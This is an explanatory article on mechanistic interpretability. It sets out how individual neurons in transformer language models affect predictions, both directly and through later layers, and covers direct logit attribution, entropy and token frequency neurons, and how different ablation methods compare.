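# How individual neurons influence a language model's output, directly and through later layers

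## Neurons, the residual stream, and three kinds of effect

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers. An MLP layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons. For each token in the text, a neuron produces a single number, its activation, which affects the prediction.

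A neuron affects the model's output by two routes. Its contribution persists to the end of the network, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. The layers in between also take the contribution as part of their input, which changes what they compute. The effects of the two routes can differ greatly in strength, and they can push scores in opposite directions. Anyone who wants to explain a prediction in terms of neurons, or to change it by setting their activations, has to know which route produces the effect.

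### One token's way through the network

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that" to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and about 3.1% to "he". Both numbers come from the last position of the prompt, which holds the token "that".

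The model starts from the token's embedding, a learned vector with 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. This vector is the first state of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then takes the current state as input and adds a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. An attention layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so it can bring something about "nurse" to the position of "that". An MLP layer works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream as a running sum, which for a single position comes to

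r_l = r_(l−1) + attn_l + mlp_l,

where r_0 is the embedding and l counts the layers in pairs. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until the end, unless a later layer adds roughly the opposite vector.

After the last layer, the final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. In the common version called RMSNorm, that measure is the square root of the mean squared entry; GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. The unembedding matrix then produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2) by taking the dot product of the normalised stream with a vector for that token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues,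 2023), a study of a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, subtracts the average logit before measuring an effect.

A similar normalisation comes before each attention and MLP layer, so those layers respond to the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all to its length.

### What one neuron adds

Let x be the normalised stream at one position. A neuron in a plain MLP, such as GPT-2's, takes the dot product of x with an input vector, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function σ:

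a = σ(w_in·x + b).

The layer then adds a·w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's output vector, a column of the layer's down projection. Training fixes this vector, so the text determines only how much of it the neuron adds. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU. With either function, the activation never falls far below zero, so the neuron in effect either adds a positive multiple of its output vector or adds almost nothing.

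Most recent models use a gated design, which comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

a = SiLU(w_gate·x)(w_up·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

The layer adds a·w_out as before. Shazeer compared gated and ungated layers at equal parameter counts, and every gated variant predicted held-out text better after full pre-training. Shazeer offers no explanation and credits "divine benevolence". This form, SwiGLU, has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

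Gating matters when intervening on a neuron because a gated activation can be strongly negative. Suppose w_gate·x is 3, so that the SiLU factor is about 2.86. If w_up·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the layer adds 5.7 times w_out. If w_up·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the layer subtracts the same amount. A negative gate value nearly shuts the neuron off, but SiLU(−1) is still about −0.27, which flips the sign of whatever it multiplies. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out both cases and note that reversing w_up and w_out together leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The sign of an activation therefore has no meaning apart from the output vector it multiplies. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two features,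 one that adds w_out and one that subtracts it. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's can be, so setting it to zero can remove a push in either direction.

In the formulas above, a neuron is a hidden unit of the MLP, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Vig and colleagues instead use the word for the entries of a layer's representation vector. The distinction matters because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual entries have no such status.

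### Total, direct and indirect effect

McGrath and colleagues treat a transformer as a causal model. The input text is set from outside the model, and every activation is a variable that a known function computes from earlier ones. An experimenter intervenes on an activation by replacing its function with a chosen constant. The activation then has that value whatever the earlier layers produced, and the rest of the network computes its output as usual. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

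Fix an input and an outcome Y, for instance the logit of one target token. In the original run the neuron has activation a, and the later layers produce outputs M. Now set the activation to a′ and let everything after it respond, so that the later layers produce M′. Write Y(a, M) for the outcome when the neuron's own contribution to the final sum uses a and the later layers contribute M. Then:

- total effect = Y(a′, M′) − Y(a, M)
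- direct effect = Y(a′, M) − Y(a, M)
- indirect effect = Y(a, M′) − Y(a, M)

Measuring the direct effect means changing the neuron's contribution while holding all later layers at their original values. For the indirect effect, the neuron's own contribution stays the same while the later layers behave as though it had changed.

These definitions go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. This is rarely possible with people, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Experimenters can do it routinely with a neural network by running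 the same prompt again.

Vig and colleagues use "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently from the definitions above, which can mislead readers. They intervene on the text and treat the neuron as a mediator. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1, and this is the total effect of the edit. Its indirect effect through a neuron is the change in that ratio when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it would have had with "man". This experiment is a patch, and under the definitions above it measures the neuron's total effect, since all later layers can respond to the change.

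### First layer and last layer

Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer, so a neuron there can affect the output indirectly only by changing the scale by which the normalisation divides the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) concentrated on last-layer neurons partly because they have only this one indirect route, though for a few of them most of the effect comes through it. Both they and McGrath and colleagues keep the scale at its original value when they compute a direct effect, so any effect of a change in scale counts as indirect.

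A first-layer neuron can affect the output through many routes. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve attention layers and twelve MLP layers, and 22 of these follow the first MLP. A signal can pass through each of the 22 or bypass it along the residual stream, which makes 2^22 routes, or about 4.2 million. Only the route that bypasses all 22 is direct. This count treats each layer as a single unit, although each MLP layer in the model has 3,072 neurons. For small transformers without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues expand the computation into a sum over end-to-end paths. The nonlinearity in an MLP prevents such a clean expansion, so the 4.2 million possible routes don't correspond to separate contributions that can be added up.

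A neuron's effect also depends on where in the text it fires. The model uses the residual stream at "nurse" to predict the token right after "nurse", so a neuron that fires there has no direct effect on the choice between "she" and "he" three words later. It can affect that choice only if a later attention layer carries its influence forward. A last-layer neuron has no attention layer after it, so its activation at "nurse" can't affect the prediction after "that" at all.

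McGrath and colleagues found that, as expected from the architecture, ablating an early layer of the Chinchilla model had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while the effect of ablating a very late layer was almost entirely direct. They measured whole layers on prompts about facts, so their results do not establish how much a single early neuron matters.

### A worked example

Suppose that a neuron has activation a = 2 and that its output vector raises the target logit by 0.5 per unit of activation. Suppose also that one neuron in a later layer takes the first neuron's contribution as input, has activation ReLU(a − 1), and raises the target logit by 3 per unit. Leaving out everything else,

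target logit = 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1).

Now ablate the first neuron by setting a to zero. Four runs give all the numbers.

| Run | First neuron's own contribution | Later neuron's contribution | Target logit | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |
| a = 0, later neuron responds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (total effect) |
| a = 0, later neuron held | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 (direct effect) |
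| a = 2, later neuron as if a = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 (indirect effect) |

By the definitions, the total, direct and indirect effects are −4, −1 and −3, though people commonly quote them without the minus sign. Someone who looked only at the neuron's output vector would find a quarter of its influence. The later neuron has a threshold at a = 1, so turning the first neuron down to 1 removes the whole indirect contribution, and turning it down from 1 to 0 removes only the remaining 0.5 of direct contribution.

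Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. If the later neuron lowered the target logit by 1 per unit instead of raising it by 3, the ablation would still lower the logit by 1 directly, but it would also raise it by 1 indirectly. The logit would be zero both before and after the ablation.

### When the effects add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect (1 + 3 = 4) because the logit is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the first neuron's own contribution and one that depends on the later neuron. The ReLU makes the second part nonlinear, but this nonlinearity is entirely within the indirect path, so the two effects still sum to the total.

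The residual stream gives a real transformer the same form. Let u be the target token's unembedding vector, s the scale of the final normalisation, c everything in the final stream that does not depend on the neuron, and R(a) the sum of whatever the later layers add. Then

target logit = u·(c + a·w_out + R(a))/s.

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) derives this split for an attention head, leaving out the normalisation. McGrath and colleagues show that logits are linear in the layer outputs as long as the scale s stays constant. So when s is fixed, the direct and indirect effects on logits add up exactly to the total effect, however complicated R is.

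The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect when the routes interact, meaning that the strength of one depends on the state of the other. Suppose the logit is the product a·b, where a is the neuron's activation and b = ReLU(a − 1) is the later neuron's. At a = 2 the logit is 2, and setting a to zero brings it to zero, a total effect of 2. Holding b at 1 while a goes to zero also lowers the logit by 2 (the direct effect), and so does keeping a at 2 while b goes to zero (the indirect effect). The two effects sum to 4, twice the total. In the opposite direction, from a = 0 to a = 2, neither change alone affects the logit, so the sum is zero, yet the logit rises by 2. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a similar medical case, in which a drug activates a protein and only the two together attack the disease, so the direct and indirect effects are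 both zero even though the patient recovers. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

In a transformer, the direct and indirect effects can interact in several ways. The scale s depends on the whole final stream, so unless it is held fixed, a change through one route alters the divisor applied to the other. Measuring the outcome as a probability can also create interaction. If the target in the worked example has a single competitor with a logit of zero, its probability starts at 98.2%. The direct effect of the ablation lowers it by 2.9 percentage points and the indirect effect by 25.1, but the total effect is a fall of 48.2 points, well above their sum of 28.0, because softmax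 is flat near certainty and steep near 50%. The indirect routes can also interact with one another, which a split into direct and indirect effects doesn't show. If a gated neuron in layer 10 receives its gate input from layer 5 and its other input from layer 8, blocking either source can silence it, and each source then seems to account for the entire effect.

Vig and colleagues measured the outcome as a ratio of probabilities, yet they found that the total effect in GPT-2 was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. Another remedy is to measure the indirect effect with the neuron already at its new value, as Y(a′, M′) − Y(a′, M). *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) does this on a log-odds scale. The direct and indirect effects then always sum to the total,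 but all interaction is counted as part of the indirect effect.

Some of the newest models don't use a plain running sum. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the residual stream consists of several parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer with weights that depend partly on the input. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes another design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. Kimi's 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 uses this design. In these designs, a change in one neuron can alter the weight that later layers give to every other contribution, so a definition of the direct effect has to specify whether the weights stay fixed. How much this matters will vary from model to model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model mixes its four streams mainly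 in early layers and from layer 22 on mostly carries each one forward separately, much like an ordinary residual stream.

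## The direct path from a neuron to the vocabulary

If the final normalisation's scale is held fixed, the direct path from a neuron to the logits is linear, so the neuron's direct effect can be calculated from its activation and the model's weights without running the model again. This calculation is called direct logit attribution.

### The calculation

The formula for the target logit in the previous section contains one term for the neuron's own contribution. For a token t with unembedding vector u_t, that term is

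a·(u_t·w_out)/s.

The direct-path calculation takes the neuron's activation a, its output vector w_out, each token's unembedding vector and the scale s from the original run, and gives one number per token in the vocabulary. Suppose the activation is 6, the scale is 20, and the output vector's dot product is 5 with one token's unembedding vector and 1 with another's. The neuron then adds 6 × 5 / 20 = 1.5 to the first token's logit and 6 × 1 / 20 = 0.3 to the second's. Only the difference of 1.2 affects the choice between the two tokens, and it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

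The same calculation works for attention heads and for the embedding. Together with a few bias terms, the contributions add up exactly to the model's logit, so the method is a convenient way to list the components behind a prediction. The formula measures the neuron's contribution relative to an activation of zero. Replacing a with a minus its average measures the contribution relative to the neuron's average activation instead.

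After dividing by the scale, the final normalisation multiplies each entry of the stream by a learned weight, and u_t must include these weights. In the Gemma-2 model that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines, they range from about −0.1 to 82.5, so leaving them out changes the result drastically.

### What a fixed scale leaves out

In an ordinary run, the neuron's contribution also affects the scale. Write r for the final stream (after subtracting the mean, in models with LayerNorm) and L_t for the token's logit without bias terms. If the scale can respond, a small increase in the activation changes the logit, per unit of activation, by

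(u_t·w_out)/s − L_t·(r·w_out)/|r|².

The first term is direct logit attribution, and the second comes from the change in scale. When the output vector points partly along the stream, a higher activation makes the stream longer, which shrinks every logit in proportion to that logit's size. Both terms are proportional to the size of the output vector, so a small output vector doesn't by itself make the second term negligible relative to the first.

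Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the omission matters for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation scale, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with direct logit attribution. They call this change the direct effect, although it includes the effect of the new scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Because they compared single logits, part of the discrepancy may be an equal shift in every token's logit, which wouldn't change any probability. Still, a discrepancy this large is a good reason to treat small attribution scores with caution.

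### Output vectors as lists of tokens

If we leave out a and s, the calculation needs no input text. We can rank every token by the dot product of its unembedding vector with w_out. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. In a gated model the activation can be negative, and then the neuron suppresses the top tokens and promotes the bottom ones. This method is an example of the logit lens, which means applying the unembedding to something earlier than the final stream, in this case the neuron's output vector.

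The top tokens in such a list can be meaningless. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a vector pointing in a random direction would give its highest-scoring token a score more than four standard deviations above the average by chance. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the list means anything. The evidence is stronger when the top tokens are related to one another or score far above the rest.

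### The " an" neuron

The best-known neuron with a clear direct effect is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. Participants in a 48-hour hackathon found it while investigating how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the following word, which the model has not yet produced.

They could not find a prompt that made GPT-2 Small predict " an" (the token includes the leading space), so they switched to GPT-2 Large. Given a prompt about picking fruit that mentioned an apple, the larger model assigned " an" a probability of 64%. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer and plotted the logit of " an" minus that of " a". The difference moved towards " a", the more common word, through the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31.

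To test this causally, they replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model prefer " a", and patched activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Among the MLPs, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Patching the whole MLP of layer 31 restored 49% of the original difference between the two logits, while patching neuron 892 alone restored 50%, so the rest of the layer contributed nothing on balance. The logit lens had made layer 31 look almost entirely responsible, yet patching it restored only about half the difference. The team suspected that a later layer, perhaps MLP 33, was still adding to " a" in the patched run, which would be an indirect effect that the logit lens can't show.

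The neuron's weights fit this account. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the neuron's output vector has a far higher dot product with " an" than with ordinary tokens such as " any" or " had". The few other outliers are variants such as " An" and "an". No other neuron in the model has nearly as high a dot product with " an". The neuron's input vector is also aligned with " an", which led the team to suspect that the neuron partly amplifies a signal already in the residual stream.

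The team then ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. These activations occurred naturally, in contexts where other neurons may well have favoured " an" too, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if someone set the neuron to a high value in an unrelated context, which is what clamping experiments test. Even with this neuron, the model isn't good at predicting " an", which appeared 12,000 times in the text but was the top prediction only 1,500 times.

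Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a " though" neuron, but its activation tracked that prediction poorly because it also promotes " however". The team therefore searched for neuron-token pairs in which each stood out for the other. The five best pairs, led by neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i", all showed a strong relation between activation and prediction.

### Dot product or cosine

When the team published the result, a reader asked why they had used the dot product rather than cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both vectors. The team replied that the logit is computed from the dot product, so if two neurons point in the same direction, the one with the longer output vector has more influence. The reader objected that the length of an output vector is partly arbitrary, since a model could have larger input weights and smaller output weights and behave the same.

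The objection is correct about the weights. In a gated neuron, doubling w_up and halving w_out leaves the model unchanged, because the activation doubles. The same is true of a ReLU neuron if its input vector and bias are doubled and its output vector is halved, but only approximately true with GPT-2's GELU. So a neuron with a modest dot product can contribute more to a logit than one with a large dot product, if its activations are larger. The team accepted this and suggested weighting the dot product by the size of the input weights. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by including the activation a, because rescaling doesn't change a·w_out. Neither measure is adequate for ranking neurons without running the model.

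Cosine similarity also removes the length of the token's vector. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that, in models such as GPT-2, less probable tokens tend to have longer unembedding vectors. A ranking by dot product therefore favours rare tokens. The hackathon team also found that a group of very odd tokens had extremely high dot products with many neurons, especially neuron 3354 in layer 35. That neuron does change those tokens' logits by a lot, but a token that starts with a very low logit gains almost no probability.

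### Vocabulary alignment in newer models

A similar 2025 analysis of Llama 3.2 1B also produced a mixture of clear and meaningless lists. Among the first 20 neurons of layer 13 (of 16), neuron 6's strongest tokens were variants of "coming" (top score 0.312), neuron 9's were variants of "St" (0.206), and neuron 14's were variants of "det" (0.225). Neuron 0's list began with "hazi", "unders" and "Lak", with scores between 0.07 and 0.08, which looks like chance. Across the model, a minority of neurons had high scores, mostly in later layers. The scores were absolute values, so they don't show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token. The calculation also left out the final normalisation's learned weights, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the clusters of related tokens.

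In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use a better measure of how far a few tokens stand apart, the kurtosis of a neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when most scores are ordinary and a few are extreme. Earlier work had identified "concept vectors", neurons that strongly promote a single concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-2, kurtosis rose sharply early in training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers, so the model learns this alignment during training.

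Most neurons mix several concepts, and a list of top tokens separates them poorly. Avrahamy and colleagues tried repeatedly taking a weight vector's top tokens, masking them and taking the next ones. In Gemma-2, the resulting descriptions did no better than chance at identifying text that activates the neuron. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to the weight vector that have high kurtosis. When they removed one such direction from an output vector and had the model put the vector into words, that direction's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different direction made them slightly more common. This test shows that the directions separate the vector's content, but it does not measure how much each one changes an ordinary next-token prediction.

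### Entropy neurons

Some neurons have nearly flat lists but still strongly affect the model's output. Researchers found a group of them in the last layer of GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues explained how these neurons work.

Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually long output vectors but affect all logits almost equally. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine between each neuron's output vector and every token's unembedding vector, then looked for neurons whose output vectors had a large norm and whose cosines varied little across tokens. Such neurons seem nearly useless when measured by direct logit attribution, but training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and would probably have shrunk their output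 vectors if they had no function.

The first part of the explanation is that the unembedding amplifies some directions of the stream much more than others. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions by how much they are amplified. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. Stolfo and colleagues call the directions from there on an effective null space. The output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in this space.

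Through the final normalisation, an entropy neuron can make the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. Suppose that everything else in the final stream forms a vector of length 8, and that the neuron adds a vector of length 6 at a right angle to it. The stream's length is now 10, so the normalisation divides by a scale that is 25% larger, and every logit shrinks to 80% of what it would have been. If the two leading tokens would have had logits of 5 and 2.5, they now have 4 and 2. If these were the only two tokens, the leading token's probability would fall from 92.4% to 88.1%.

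To separate this route from the direct one, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale allowed to change and once with it fixed at its original value. They measured the absolute change in the loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token. The two versions gave about the same result for 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, but for six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. They suspect this is due to differences in architecture and training. Dropout is one possible cause, since a Pythia model trained with it had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical one trained without it.

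Baroni and colleagues also tested the mechanism by replacing the changing scale in GPT-2 models with a constant and fine-tuning the models to adapt. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the altered model. The altered model was also more confident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, although they think the missing effect of the entropy neurons is not the only cause.

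### How null the null space is

The smallest singular directions of the unembedding affect predictions more than their size suggests. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by replacing the part of the final state that lies in the smallest 5% of directions with its average over other documents. The scale was held fixed, so the change could affect the output only through the direct path. The replacement moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted distribution several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

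Xu's explanation depends on which tokens a measure counts. Suppose a model's prediction is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε shifts the prediction noticeably. The same change to the logits of two very improbable tokens has no noticeable effect on the prediction. Measures that count every token equally, such as the variance Stolfo and colleagues used to find entropy neurons, don't distinguish between these cases. In all ten models, the smallest directions contained a disproportionate share of the difference between the two leading tokens.

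A neuron whose output vector lies in these directions can therefore have a real direct effect on a close choice, as well as an effect through the scale. This might partly explain why the scale accounts for so little of the effect in Pythia. But Xu changed whole bands of directions rather than single neurons, did not include GPT-2, and used a wider band than the roughly 1% that Stolfo and colleagues counted as null space. The results undermine the use of a small effect on the logits as proof that a neuron has no direct influence, but not the fixed-scale experiments, which measured the effect on the loss itself.

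### Tests on later models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They found candidates in all five, but those in Llama-3-8B had shorter output vectors than other neurons. A long output vector is therefore not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron, and they selected candidates by low variance across tokens and by the share of the output vector in the null space.

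Tighidet and colleagues then gave the models false statements to complete, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer from the context (Italy), from memory (France), or with something else. Setting the entropy neurons to their average changed the type of answer in at most 1% of prompts. They conclude that the neurons restrain copying from the context. In Llama-3-8B, the ablation turned 6.2% of the "something else" answers into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But it turned only 0.5% of the answers from memory into copies, less than the 0.9% for random neurons. So the evidence that these neurons protect remembered facts from a misleading context is weak, at least in that model. The experiment also didn't hold the scale fixed, so it doesn't establish by which route the neurons act in newer models.

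Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often changes how confident a model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found no evidence that entropy neurons cause this change, since the base and post-trained versions largely shared the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also described a second kind of neuron that regulates confidence, the token frequency neuron. When the context gives little information about the next token, a sensible default is to give each token a probability close to its overall frequency in text. Token frequency neurons move the output towards or away from this default by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

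To find neurons that affect the loss by shifting logits according to token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the public training text of Pythia 410M. The centred log frequencies form a direction in the space of logits. They ablated last-layer neurons twice, once normally and once with the logits restored to their original value along that direction. For some neurons, much of the effect on the loss disappeared when the logits were restored. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B with the same test.

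These neurons act on the logits themselves, so direct logit attribution does capture their effect. A list of top tokens can easily miss it, because the effect consists of small changes across the whole vocabulary. Raising the activation of neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the frequency distribution, even though the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

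*Distributed Specialization* (2025) later studied the neurons that matter for rare tokens and concluded that models spread the processing of these tokens over many neurons instead of confining it to a separate module.

### Entropy neurons in repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can predict the second copy with great confidence by following the first. Induction heads, a type of attention head, do this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens of web text twice in a row. In the second copy, the loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

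The strongest of these was neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. In naturally occurring repeats of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence where that confidence is highest, which raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right but reduces it a lot when the prediction is wrong. In one example, the model confidently but incorrectly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss.

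The induction heads help activate the neuron. Forcing the most important one to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. When Stolfo and colleagues instead replaced that head's output with its average output on repeated text, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a general signal that text is repeating, and hardly at all to which token comes next.

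### Why early neurons are hard to read

Direct logit attribution gives the correct direct effect for a neuron in an early layer, but the top tokens are not a reliable description of what the neuron does, because most of its influence usually passes through later layers. Those layers can respond to directions that have no particular relation to the unembedding and then add quite different vectors to the residual stream.

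*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested stopping a model's computation early by applying the final unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. Only 0.3% to 1.4% of the predictions were acceptable, depending on the text. When a fitted matrix first converted the stream into the form the unembedding requires, 61% to 78% were acceptable. The stream already contained the information, but in a form the unembedding couldn't use. A rotation with a uniform change of scale couldn't replace the fitted matrix, which has to suppress some directions more than others. The experiment tested the whole stream rather than one neuron, but the same mismatch applies to a neuron's output vector that forms part of the stream at that layer.

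Even a clean list of tokens can be misleading in an early layer. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a vector that points towards "apple" may only represent that the current token is "apple". Later layers can use that information, but it doesn't mean the model predicts "apple" as the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 of its 32 layers for their main tests because the residual stream is best aligned with the unembedding in the middle-to-late layers. Jacobian lenses, which average the effect of later layers, correct for part of the mismatch.

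## Measuring influence by changing activations

Later layers are nonlinear, so no simple formula gives a neuron's influence through them. Researchers therefore change the neuron's activation and run the model again on the same prompt. The difference between the two outputs is the neuron's total effect, which depends on the value that replaces the original activation.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

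Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It measures what the neuron contributes compared with adding nothing at all.

Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, so it measures the effect of the neuron's deviation from that average. Running the model over the dataset once gives the averages for every neuron.

Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen input. It measures how much the output depends on the neuron having its original activation rather than the one from the other input. A single draw may be unrepresentative, so researchers average the effect over several. McGrath and colleagues drew from 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variation between draws.

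The three methods can give quite different answers when a later layer has a threshold. In the earlier example, the target logit was 0.5a + 3·ReLU(a − 1), so an activation of 2 gave a logit of 4. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 4. Mean ablation sets the activation to 1, which lowers the logit by 3.5. Resampling leaves the logit at 4 half the time and lowers it to 0 the other half, so the average fall is 2. All three results are correct, because each method compares the original activation with a different baseline.

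The measured effect also depends on the dataset. If every prompt asks for a capital city, a neuron that promotes capital cities may have nearly the same activation on all of them. Mean ablation would then show almost no effect, while zero ablation could show a large one.

### Why zero can be an abnormal value

Suppose a neuron's activation is between 4 and 6 on every input. The neuron then adds roughly 5·w_out to the residual stream whatever the text, and later layers have adapted to that constant during training. Setting the activation to zero removes it and puts the stream in a state that no training text produced. Later layers may then behave erratically, and the measured effect includes this disruption.

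Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information about the input later layers would have used. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training input. Resampling can also cause spoofing, because the new value may conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

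For a single MLP neuron, zero is often a normal activation, especially with ReLU. Setting activations to zero is riskier when an experiment does it to many components at once. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model needed more parts when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

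### Comparisons of ablation methods

Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task, which they find by gradient descent. A constant contains no information about the input, so if another constant does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested this "optimal ablation" on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

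The choice of ablation method also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson ranked components using each method, then compared those rankings with one produced by patching in values from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

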